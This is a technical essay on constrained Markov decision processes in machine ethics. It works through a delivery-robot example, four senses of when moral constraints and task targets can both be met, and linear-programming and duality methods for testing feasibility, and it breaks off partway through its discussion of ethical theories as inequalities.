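# Joint Satisfiability of Moral Constraints and Agent Objectives in Sequential Decision Problems

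## Sequential decisions, objectives and moral constraints

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts many times, and each action affects the situation in which it acts next. Examples include a robot carrying parcels across a town and an operator releasing water from a dam. The agent's individual objective is to do its task well. It may also be under moral constraints, which limit how it may do the task. The robot's objective, for example, is to arrive quickly, and one moral constraint is that it should not run anyone over.

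A moral constraint and a target for the task are jointly satisfiable when a single course of action meets both. When does such a course of action exist, and if it does, what follows for the agent's designers?

Two fields, machine ethics and constrained planning, work on these questions. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) define machine ethics in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour. Constrained planning looks for the best plan within fixed limits, which may concern ethics, law or fuel. The two fields overlap a good deal. For instance, in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) maximise the utility of a mission "such as going quickly from A to B", subject to a formula in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) that prohibits whole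 classes of behaviour.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model in both fields is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, build it from these parts:

- a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
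- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the number of points the agent can expect from that step;
- a probability distribution over starting states, written $d$ here;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This matters for ethics because a rule based only on the present state will not account for a promise the robot made an hour ago unless the state description includes that promise.

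A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one action in every state, while a randomised policy spreads the probability over several actions. Both are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. A more general policy could use everything the agent remembers.

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect:

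$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid \pi \,\right]$$

The powers of $\gamma$ discount later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. When the process stops after a known number of steps, researchers usually add up the undiscounted rewards instead. Discounting injuries in the same way is mathematically convenient, but it makes a late injury count for less than an early one, which is harder to defend morally.

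A discounted problem of this kind with only one reward to maximise always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so randomising gains nothing. Roijers and colleagues restate this classical theorem. It no longer holds once the problem includes a constraint, as a very small example shows.

### A delivery robot with three policies

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every minute on the road, without discounting. It has three policies. Short goes through a crowded market and takes two minutes, for a task value of 8, with a 0.10 chance of injuring someone. Long goes round the market in five minutes, for a value of 5, and injures nobody. Stay leaves the robot in its depot, with value 0 and no risk. (A robot that hurt someone on one trip in ten would not be on the streets for long. The figure is large to keep the arithmetic visible.)

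On a graph with the chance of injury on the horizontal axis and task value on the vertical axis, Stay is at the origin, Long is directly above it at (0, 5), and Short is at (0.10, 8).

The robot can also choose at random before it leaves, taking Short with probability $p$ and Long otherwise. Its task value is then $8p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 3p$, and its chance of injuring someone is $0.10p$. At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, these are 6.5 and 0.05. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the point moves along the straight line from Long to Short. Random choices that include Stay cover the rest of the triangle.

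If the chance of injury may not exceed 0.05, the best deterministic policy is Long, with a value of 5. An even lottery between Short and Long also complies and has an expected value of 6.5. But the shoppers might not accept this as compliance, because their risk is 0.05 only before the draw. If the lottery selects Short, they face the full 0.10 chance of injury.

The flat-sided shape in the example also holds more generally. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that in a finite discounted MDP with several rewards, the attainable combinations of values form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or cube) whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. The proof assumes that the starting distribution covers the states well enough. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) gives the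 same shape for stationary randomised policies, assuming the process can start in any state. Under these conditions, a policy that randomises state by state can match the average values of any lottery over whole policies.

### Two rewards instead of one

A multi-objective MDP is an MDP whose reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, so it can keep the robot's task value and risk separate. Here the reward is $(r_{\text{task}}, r_{\text{moral}})$, where $r_{\text{moral}}$ is −1 if the robot injures someone and 0 otherwise. Assuming at most one injury per trip, Short has the value $(8, -0.10)$, Long $(5, 0)$ and Stay $(0, 0)$.

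Lists of numbers cannot always be ranked. Long is better than Stay because it does as well morally and better on the task, but Short and Long cannot be ranked without information about priorities. A constraint is one drastic way to add that information. As Roijers and colleagues point out, any policy that fails a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it does otherwise. If the constraint is that nobody may get hurt, Stay ranks above Short even though Stay delivers nothing.

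One approach is to combine objectives and moral constraints in a single reward and have the agent maximise it. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one number can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this tends to work in practice. A reservoir engineer puts a large penalty on floods, a bonus on electricity and a small penalty on dry fields, looks at what the agent does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer has then tried only a few of the possible combinations and, worse, has decided how much flood risk to accept for a full irrigation channel, which was the government's decision to make.

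Blending rewards into one also makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. In Hayes and colleagues' example, a robot has smashed a vase and somebody asks why it did not swerve. With one blended reward, the only available explanation is that swerving would have reduced value by 3.451 units. With separate rewards, the explanation is that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%, which is a trade-off the owner can dispute.

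Another problem is that moral objectives typically lack a common scale, so the result of adding them up depends on the scales the designer happened to choose (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*).

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue on philosophical grounds, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, that morality and self-interest are separate domains, and that what is best for an agent is sometimes what it ought not to do. They conclude that a policy can be called morally good or bad only if the model has a separate moral reward. They apply this to an experiment in which a Pac-Man player learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The learned rewards mixed game points with the intended moral penalties, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the player's behaviour moral, even when it leaves the ghosts alone.

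Some evidence suggests that the separation also helps programmers. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a simulated car obey a rule about speed near pedestrians. Each expert tried both editing the car's reward and stating the rule as a separate constraint. Every policy produced with the constraint obeyed the rule and was optimal for the task. Most of the policies produced by editing the reward either broke the rule or made the car drive more slowly than the rule required. Writing the constraint took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing the reward. However, the sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own method.

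A designer can still add the two rewards together later, multiplying the moral one by a factor called the ethical weight. Keeping them separate at first at least makes this weight explicit.

### Why the constraint applies to policies

Everyday moral rules are mostly about acts: do not hit, do not steal. In a sequential problem it is often impossible to judge an act by itself, because its consequences depend on what the agent does afterwards. The mathematics makes this explicit. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and following policy $\pi$ from then on, is

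$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right]$$

The last term, $V^{\pi}(s')$, is the value of everything still to come, and it depends on the policy. The equation holds for both moral reward and task reward.

The robot's first move under Short, turning out of the depot towards the market, hurts nobody in itself. The chance of an injury is 0.10 if the robot then drives on through the crowd, but would be zero if it turned back at the first stall. Whether the robot may turn towards the market therefore depends on what it will do when it gets there.

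Conversely, Knoks and Slavkovik observe that a step with a negative reward can be good in a wider sense if it belongs to the best policy. A robot that blocks the pavement for a minute to let an ambulance through does something mildly bad at that moment, and a rule based only on that moment would forbid it.

Some machine-ethics systems use an "ethical governor", a component that checks each action as it comes up and labels it required, permitted or prohibited. Svegliato and colleagues call this design myopic because it considers only the immediate reaction and not the sequence of actions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) instead describes an agent that fulfils its obligations through sequences of actions. If the agent is obliged to reach a moral goal, then in each state only the action selected by a policy trained for that goal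 counts as fulfilling the obligation. If it is obliged to respect a constraint, it can follow any sequence along which a violation stays sufficiently unlikely.

In general terms, then, a moral constraint is a test that a whole policy passes or fails. Svegliato and colleagues write it as a function $\rho$ that sorts all policies into moral and immoral ones, and the agent's problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi).$$

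The policy that is best for the task alone may be permitted or forbidden. If it is permitted, the agent can satisfy the constraint without doing any worse at the task.

### Three forms of constraint

The simplest test uses a list of forbidden states. For a deterministic policy, Svegliato and colleagues require that $T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0$ for every state $s$ and every forbidden state $f$, so the agent must never take an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. In their driving simulations, the forbidden states were speeding and, in a stricter version, also driving at normal speed among many pedestrians. For the delivery robot, forbidding the state "someone is injured" rules out Short and every lottery that gives Short any chance, even one in a million.

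A limit on expected violations is less strict. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty over the whole process may not exceed a tolerance $\tau$. With one penalty point per injury and $\tau = 0.05$, the robot may use any lottery that picks Short with probability at most 0.5.

Under this form, the simulated car had duties to drive carefully and smoothly. It neglected the first by driving at high speed, or at normal speed among many pedestrians, and the second by driving at low speed when there were few pedestrians. On the first of three routes, compliance reduced the task value by 16.07% at a tolerance of 3, 11.96% at 6 and 7.91% at 9. Forbidding states had reduced it by 14.55%, or 21.13% in the stricter version. At the loosest tolerance, the car chose at random between normal and high speed on the first road when there were few pedestrians, much as the robot draws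 lots.

A limit on the expected number of violations constrains only the average, so a policy that commits ten violations on one trip in ten and none on the others satisfies a limit of one expected violation per trip.

The third form is a moral score to be maximised. Only policies with the highest attainable total moral reward are permissible, and the agent chooses among them according to its task objective. Utilitarianism has this form, with the well-being of everyone affected as the score. If the robot's score is minus the chance of injury, Long and Stay tie for the highest score, and the robot chooses Long because it does better on the task.

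But suppose the parcel contains insulin, and the score adds 1 for delivering it by either route. Long then scores 1, Short 0.9 and Stay 0. Doing nothing becomes a moral failure, although it was acceptable under the other two tests.

The forms also differ in whether a compliant policy is guaranteed to exist. In a finite discounted MDP, some policy always attains the highest moral score, so a requirement to maximize that score can always be met on its own, though the best available policy may still be a bad one. Forbidden states and tolerances may be impossible to satisfy. If the robot were a danger to someone on both routes and also when parked in its depot, no policy would comply with a ban on all risk of injury.

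## Four meanings of "both can be met"

Saying that an agent's objective and its moral constraint "can both be met" can mean four things. In the list below, "value" means value on the individual objective, $V^{\pi}$, and a "compliant" policy is one that passes the moral test $\rho$.

- (a) The constraint is feasible: at least one policy complies.
- (b) A best compliant policy exists: some compliant policy has a value at least as high as that of every other compliant policy.
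- (c) The constraint and a target $v$ are jointly satisfiable: some compliant policy has $V^{\pi} \ge v$.
- (d) The constraint is free: some policy that is best for the objective, with no constraint at all, already complies.

Two policies may tie for the highest task value when only one of them complies. Claim (d) is then true, but an agent that optimises the task alone may choose the non-compliant one. A designer who wants to leave the constraint out needs to know that every task-optimal policy complies.

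### Which claims follow from which

Claim (d) implies (b), because a compliant policy that is best among all policies is also best among the compliant ones. Claims (b) and (c) each imply (a), because each requires a compliant policy to exist. If (d) holds, then (c) holds for every target that any policy can reach. The reverse implications fail in general. Neither (a) nor (b) implies (c), because every compliant policy may fall short of the target.

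The target $v$ determines how (c) relates to (a) and (d). If $v$ is so low that every policy reaches it, (c) is the same as (a). If $v$ is the highest value that any policy attains, (c) is the same as (d). For targets in between, the agent can comply and reach $v$ if and only if the best compliant policy has a value of at least $v$.

(a) usually implies (b). A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so if any of them comply, one of those is the best. The same holds for randomised policies in a finite discounted MDP, provided the constraint limits expected violations to "at most" some number. But suppose the delivery robot's chance of injuring someone must be strictly below 0.05. A lottery that picks Short with probability 0.49 complies and is worth 6.47. Raising the probability to 0.499 still complies and is worth 6.497. Any compliant lottery can be improved this way, so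 none is best.

The same gap can occur without a strict limit when the objectives include long-run averages. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) allows for problems in which policies can come arbitrarily close to some best trade-off without reaching it. This rarely matters in practice, because a designer can accept a policy that falls a thousandth of a point short.

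### The robot with a target

Suppose the robot's owner wants a task value of at least 7, and the town allows at most a 0.05 chance of injury per trip. Each demand can be met alone, since Long injures nobody and Short is worth 8.

To meet both, the robot would have to choose randomly between Short and Long. The value of such a lottery, $5 + 3p$, reaches 7 only if Short's probability $p$ is at least $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The chance of injury is then 0.067, which is too high. An even lottery just meets the tolerance but is worth only 6.5. Adding Stay to the lottery does not help, because the robot earns nothing by staying in its depot.

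| Claim | Robot with tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|
| (a) feasible | True: Long complies |
| (b) best compliant policy exists | True: an even lottery between Short and Long, worth 6.5 |
| (c) with target 6 | True: picking Short one time in three gives 6, at risk 0.033 |
| (c) with target 7 | False: reaching 7 takes a risk of at least 0.067 |
| (d) free | False: Short is best for the task, at risk 0.10 |

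For any target $v$ between 5 and 8, the smallest tolerance at which both demands can be met is $(v-5)/30$. Each extra point of task value adds 0.033 to the risk. If the shoppers refuse a lottery, the agent must choose Short with certainty to meet a target of 7, which requires a tolerance of 0.10.

### Realizable systems and the price of morality

Svegliato and colleagues call a system realizable if at least one of its policies satisfies the moral principle, and unrealizable otherwise. Realizability is claim (a). Their "optimal moral policy" $\pi^*_\rho$ has the highest task value among the moral policies, as in (b). The "optimal amoral policy" $\pi^*$ has the highest task value when the moral principle is ignored. The paper does not assume (d).

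They define the price of morality as the largest difference between the values of these two policies in any state:

$$\psi = \max_{s \in S}\, \left|\, V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \,\right|$$

Taking the maximum loss over all states can give a different answer from comparing the two policies at the start. Suppose the town bans all risk of injury. From the depot, the robot then gets a value of 5 instead of 8, a loss of 3. Now suppose the robot is at the first market stall, one minute from the depot. Without the ban, it would drive on and deliver a minute later, for a value of 9. Under the ban, it must go back and take the long way round, which takes six minutes and leaves a value of 4. The loss at the stall is 5, so the price of morality is at least 5, even though a robot that takes Long never goes near the stall. A designer who knows that every trip starts at the depot will care more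 about the loss of 3.

If the price of morality is zero, some task-optimal policy complies, which is meaning (d). The price is undefined for an unrealizable system because there is no moral policy to compare.

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, had applied the same definitions a year earlier to a simulated robot crossing a library. The robot had duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people, so it took a longer path than it otherwise would have, at a loss of 12.7, or 15.2%.

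A computer can find both optimal policies exactly in a problem that small, but in larger ones researchers have to compare trained agents. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) does this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and builds better tools. One of its rules, No Killing, protects harmless creatures such as cows and snails. These are an easy source of food, but an agent can grow plants instead.

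An agent trained without the rule scored 37.1 points on average and killed in 95% of its episodes, so (d) looks false here. The agents trained to comply most strictly scored about 31 or 32. Since several training methods gave much the same result, Singh and colleagues attribute the gap of 5 to 6 points to compliance in this environment rather than to a defect in any one method.

That is reasonable, but all the methods used the same learning algorithm and network, so the comparison would not reveal a weakness they shared. One result also suggests that the agents fell short of the best compliant score. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of kills tolerated per episode from one to two to four, the average score fell slightly, from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24. Loosening a limit cannot lower the best compliant score, because every policy that complied before still complies. The drop may be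 noise, since each setting had only three training runs, or it may come from the small penalty that training put on kills within the limit. In either case, a compliant agent's score is only a lower bound on the best compliant score.

An agent that scores 31 and practically never kills is good evidence for claim (c) with a target of 31. It does not show whether the claim holds for a target of 35. One trained agent reached 35.3, but it killed in 76% of its episodes.

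A second rule, Proportional Force, forbids killing a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away. The agent trained without any rule did this only about 14 times in a million steps, so (d) holds if the constraint has even a small tolerance. Moral training then has little to improve and can still make the agent worse. With one version, which used a utility function fitted to earlier agents' episodes, the agent scored about 1.5 points lower and was no safer.

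Whether (d) holds also depends on the designer's choices. A third rule limits how much wood the agent may cut, and Singh and colleagues deliberately set that limit below what the unconstrained agent usually took.

### Ethical-optimal policies

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a more demanding moral test. For them, a moral value such as civility consists of a set of norms and a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The agent receives a reward of −1 whenever it breaks a norm and a positive reward for praiseworthy actions. Write $V_N$ for the value of a policy on the norms, $V_E$ for its value on praiseworthy action and $V_0$ for its value on the individual objective. A policy $\pi$ is ethical if

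$$V_N^{\pi} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}.$$

An ethical-optimal policy has the highest $V_0$ among the ethical policies. It is the best compliant policy from claim (b), with "ethical" as the constraint.

The maximum in this definition covers all policies, including those that break norms. Suppose the robot is carrying insulin and earns praise only if it delivers within three minutes, while a norm forbids injuring anyone. Only Short earns the praise, but it may break the norm, while Long breaks no norm and earns no praise. No policy is therefore ethical under this definition, although Long seems perfectly decent.

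Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that at least one ethical policy exists. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition may seem too restrictive, and defend it as what their guarantees require. (Their main theorem concerns how to reward an agent so that it learns an ethical-optimal policy.)

In one example game, an agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. The agent gains 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that. The best policy for the task breaks the norm against hitting the other agent and has a value of 4.67. Another policy respects the norm but earns only half of the attainable praise for using the bin, and has a value of 1.43. The ethical-optimal policy always uses the bin and has a value of 0.59.

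Measured from the start, the ethical agent's value is 4.08 points lower, a loss of 87% of the task value. The two values are exactly what an agent would get by arriving on the fourth step and on the sixth, so the ethical agent is only two steps late, but the game's discount factor of 0.7 shrinks later rewards very quickly. The agent can meet both demands if the target is to reach the destination, but not if the target is a value of 4.

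### Compliance by doing nothing

An agent that stands still complies with any list of prohibitions, provided that doing so hurts nobody. The robot's policy Stay is enough to make (a) true.

Claim (b) excludes Stay as long as some compliant policy does better, as Long does. But suppose roadworks close the way round the market, leaving only Short and Stay, and the town bans all risk. Stay is now the best compliant policy, so (b) is true. Starting from the depot, the robot earns 0 points, when it could have earned 8 without the ban. A designer who checks only whether an optimal moral policy exists will not detect this loss, but one who also checks for a task value above zero will.

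An obligation to deliver would rule out inaction, as the moral score for delivering insulin did, but it would also put part of the task into the moral constraint. That is hard to justify if the parcel contains something ordinary, such as a pair of shoes.

### Positive moral loops

An agent told to maximise a moral score can fail in the opposite way, by doing good and never doing its task. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that manages investments for a private business. Each donation to charity is good, so a system that always prefers the morally better course may keep donating until the business is bankrupt. The paper calls this a positive moral loop.

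The delivery robot can get into one too. Suppose it earns one moral point for every minute it helps people across a busy street, and there is always somebody waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, helping forever scores $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Helping for $n$ minutes and then leaving with the parcel scores $10\,(1 - 0.9^n)$, which is below 10 for every finite $n$, so the robot gets the highest score only if it never leaves.

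Helping forever is then the only ethical policy under the definition that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, so it is also the ethical-optimal one. The individual objective is meant to be used to choose among ethical policies, so it has no effect here.

Kolker and colleagues solve the problem by having the designer set a limit on a policy's expected total cost, where every step before the goal has a positive cost. Their planner discards all policies that exceed the limit, keeps the least morally objectionable of the rest, and from these picks the one with the lowest expected total cost.

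They also let a policy depend on both the state and the time. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state must make the same choice every time it returns to a state, so it either never donates or never stops. If the policy also depends on the time, the agent can go round the loop a few times and then leave. Given a budget of seven minutes, the delivery robot could help for two minutes and then take Long.

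This remedy puts the budget ahead of morality, so the planner rejects a morally better plan if it costs too much. Kolker and colleagues justify this order on the practical ground that stakeholders will not adopt a system that fails to achieve its goals. That will not persuade someone who thinks the business ought to give away its last pound. For everyone else, the loop is a sign that the moral score was wrong to begin with, because it gave the hundredth donation as much weight as the first.

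The remedy also gives only a weak guarantee about the task. Planning researchers normally call a policy proper if it reaches a goal with probability 1. Kolker and colleagues require only a probability above zero, because they work with a fixed number of steps, in which bad luck can prevent any policy from finishing. A policy that reaches its goal once in a thousand attempts therefore counts as proper. They also assume, without proof, that some proper policy stays within the budget.

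### What the published results establish

Most existence results of this kind in machine ethics establish (a) or (b), but they are often worded as if they established (c). Svegliato and colleagues introduce realizability by describing a system whose ethical framework is "mutually exclusive" with completing its task, but their formal definition requires only that some policy satisfy the moral principle. If the road round the market is closed and all risk is banned, the delivery robot cannot deliver anything without breaking the ban. It is still realizable under the definition because it can comply by staying in its depot.

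Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe an agent that learns to behave ethically "while pursuing its individual objective". Their definition gives the agent the best value available among the ethical policies. That value may be close to nothing, although most people would take the phrase to mean that the agent makes some progress toward its objective.

Later restatements can omit even this reference to the task. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an ethical-optimal policy, in words, as one that is optimal for the ethical objective. When Long and Stay tie on the moral score, that description fits both, whereas the original definition fits only Long.

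*MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in sequential decisions, follows the usual pattern in constrained learning. It defines the feasible policies as those whose expected costs stay within every limit, and the solution as the feasible policy with the highest task reward. This is meaning (b), and it includes no target.

Proving (a) or (b) is legitimate, and (b) leads directly to (c) if the researchers also report the value of the best compliant policy, because readers can then compare that value with what the task requires. Without it, "the agent can be ethical and pursue its goals" could be true of an agent that achieves almost nothing.

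Researchers in model checking, the automated verification of systems against formal requirements, avoid the confusion by giving the questions different names. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) explains that an achievability query checks whether some policy meets a threshold on every objective at once. If one threshold is for the task and the others are moral limits, this is (c). A numerical query finds the highest value of one objective subject to thresholds on the others, which corresponds to (b).

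Algorithms exist for both kinds of query. The one in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) takes a set of thresholds and returns true or false. When rewards are discounted, the search can be limited to randomised policies without memory. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) reviews earlier work showing that these policies can attain every achievable combination of values, so if none of them meets both the target and the moral limits, no policy with memory will either.

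## How to test whether a compliant policy exists

The delivery robot has so few policies that a person can compare them on a graph. A robot with thirty states and four actions in each has about a billion billion deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones, too many to try one at a time. If the moral constraint limits expected violations, a compliant policy exists exactly when a certain set of linear inequalities has a solution. Computers routinely solve such sets with many thousands of unknowns.

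### Occupancy measures

The method describes a policy by how often the agent ends up doing each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is a list of numbers $\mu(s,a)$, one for every state and action. Each is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted:

$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(\text{at step } t \text{ the agent is in } s \text{ and takes } a \mid \pi)$$

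With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that waits at a crossing only on its first two steps has an occupancy of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for waiting there.

If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$, the value of the policy is a weighted sum:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The same holds for an expected total of penalties. Value is linear in the occupancies, but it is a complicated function of the policy because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others.

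Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The robot cannot drive on from a market stall more often than it arrives there. For every state $s'$, the occupancies must satisfy a flow constraint:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\, \mu(s,a)$$

The left side counts the times the agent acts in $s'$. The right side counts its arrivals, either by starting there or by coming from an earlier state. Apart from $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$, there are no other conditions. Any solution belongs to a policy, which anyone can recover by dividing:

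$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}$$

A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a short proof. The same argument shows why memory doesn't help here, because for any policy, even one that uses the agent's whole history, some stationary randomised policy has the same occupancies.

### The linear program

A linear program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. To find the best compliant policy, the designer takes the occupancies as unknowns and maximises the task value:

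$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_{\text{task}}(s,a)$$

The flow constraints and $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$ keep the solution physically possible. The moral constraint is one more inequality, where $c(s,a)$ is the expected penalty for taking $a$ in $s$ and $\tau$ is the tolerance:

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \tau$$

Additional norms add more inequalities. A target for the task also adds one if the designer only wants to know whether the agent can meet both the norms and the target.

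For the delivery robot, five unknowns are enough. At the depot it can set off for the market ($x_m$), take the long way ($x_\ell$) or stay ($x_w$). At the first stall it can drive on ($x_g$) or turn back and go round ($x_b$). Since every trip ends, discounting is unnecessary. The robot starts at the depot once and acts at the stall as often as it gets there, so the flow constraints are

$$x_m + x_\ell + x_w = 1, \qquad x_g + x_b = x_m.$$

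Setting off for the market takes a minute, which counts as −1. Driving on from the stall is worth 9, turning back from it is worth 4, and taking the long way from the depot is worth 5. The program therefore maximises $-x_m + 9x_g + 4x_b + 5x_\ell$ subject to $0.10\,x_g \le 0.05$. The solution is $x_m = x_g = x_\ell = 0.5$, with the other two variables at zero. Dividing each variable by the total for its state gives a policy that uses a fair coin at the depot to choose between the market and the long way, and always drives on from the stall. Its value is 6.5, as before.

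### Why the best compliant policy may have to randomise

The flow constraints fix the total of all occupancies at $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each one is bounded. The occupancies that satisfy these constraints therefore form a polytope, whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. A linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, so an agent with no other constraints never needs to randomise.

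A moral inequality cuts off part of the polytope. What remains is still a polytope, but it can have new corners along the cut that lie between deterministic policies, such as the robot's even lottery. If anything remains, a best compliant policy exists, as *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, because the region is closed and bounded and the task value varies continuously over it.

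*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, this policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

Under constraints, the best action in a state can depend on how likely the agent was to start there, whereas without constraints one policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. Being on the right earns 1 on both the task and the moral reward. Moving there from the left earns 1 on the task but −1 morally, and staying on the left earns 0 on both. The expected moral reward must be at least zero. An agent that always starts on the left must therefore stay there. If it starts there only three-quarters of the time, it can move in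 up to a third of those cases, because the moral reward from starting on the right offsets the loss from moving.

A designer who wants the agent to comply from every starting point can solve a separate program for each one.

### Proving that no policy complies

When a solver reports that a program has no solution, linear programming gives the designer a way to verify this without trusting the solver.

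Take the robot's target of 7 with a tolerance of 0.05. Subtract 30 times the risk from the task value, and use $x_m = x_g + x_b$ to simplify:

$$(-x_m + 9x_g + 4x_b + 5x_\ell) - 30\,(0.10\,x_g) = 5x_g + 3x_b + 5x_\ell$$

The unknowns on the right add up to at most 1, so the right side is at most 5. Every policy, randomised or not, therefore satisfies

$$\text{value} \le 5 + 30 \times \text{risk}.$$

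At a risk of 0.05, the value is at most 6.5, so no policy can achieve a target of 7. This inequality is a certificate of infeasibility that a non-specialist can check by hand.

The number 30 is a shadow price, which is the task value the robot gains for each unit of extra tolerance. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise the best compliant value by 0.3. The shadow price stays at 30 for tolerances between 0 and 0.10. Above 0.10 it falls to zero, because the robot can already take Short on every trip.

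Multipliers other than 30 also give valid bounds, but weaker ones. At a tolerance of 0.05, multipliers of 20 and 40 both give a bound of 7, which is just too weak to rule out the target. Any multiplier strictly between 20 and 40 rules it out.

In general, write $C^{\pi}$ for the expected total penalty of a policy. For every multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$\text{best compliant value} \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\left(V^{\pi} - \lambda C^{\pi}\right) + \lambda\tau.$$

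This holds because a compliant policy has $C^{\pi} \le \tau$, so subtracting $\lambda C^{\pi}$ and adding $\lambda\tau$ cannot lower its score. Computing the maximum on the right is an ordinary single-reward problem, which standard methods solve quickly.

Duality also shows that the bound can be exact. In a finite discounted MDP with a feasible constraint, some $\lambda$ turns the inequality into an equality, so the best bound leaves no duality gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that there is also no gap for broad classes of problems with countably many states.

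Textbooks often state duality under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. Finite linear programs do not need the condition for duality, but it still keeps their set of optimal multipliers bounded. In convex problems with curved constraints, it rules out cases in which a duality gap remains or no multiplier gives the exact bound. At a tolerance of 0.05, Long has room to spare and the optimal multiplier is 30. At a tolerance of zero, no policy has risk below the limit, so the condition fails. Duality still holds, with a best compliant value of 5, but every multiplier from 30 upwards gives the exact bound.

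The same idea covers any number of demands. Suppose each reward $i$ must reach a threshold $\theta_i$. In a finite discounted MDP, the demands are impossible together exactly when there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for which

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \lambda_i V_i^{\pi} < \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i.$$

With weight 1 on the task and 30 on safety, the robot's weighted score is at most 5, but meeting both demands requires at least $7 - 30 \times 0.05 = 5.5$, so no policy meets both. To close the gap of 0.5, the parties must lower the target by at least half a point or raise the tolerance by at least $0.5/30 \approx 0.017$.

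The shadow price is the rate at which the robot can trade safety for speed on these particular roads, and a new bypass would change it. It does not measure how bad an injury is morally. It also does not determine the right policy. A robot that maximises task value minus 30 per injury scores 5 with Short, Long or any lottery between them, so it could take Short every day. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that when every best compliant policy randomises, the single reward built from the right multipliers also has deterministic optimal policies, and none of those solves the original problem.

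### Three ethical theories as inequalities

Svegliato and colleagues used this kind of program to give an agent three simplified ethical theories. They state each theory as a rule on policies, then rewrite it as inequalities on occupancies. The rewriting slightly changes all three rules.

Their version of divine command theory is the list of forbidden states. As a rule on policies, it applies in every state of the model. In the program it becomes

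$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0$$

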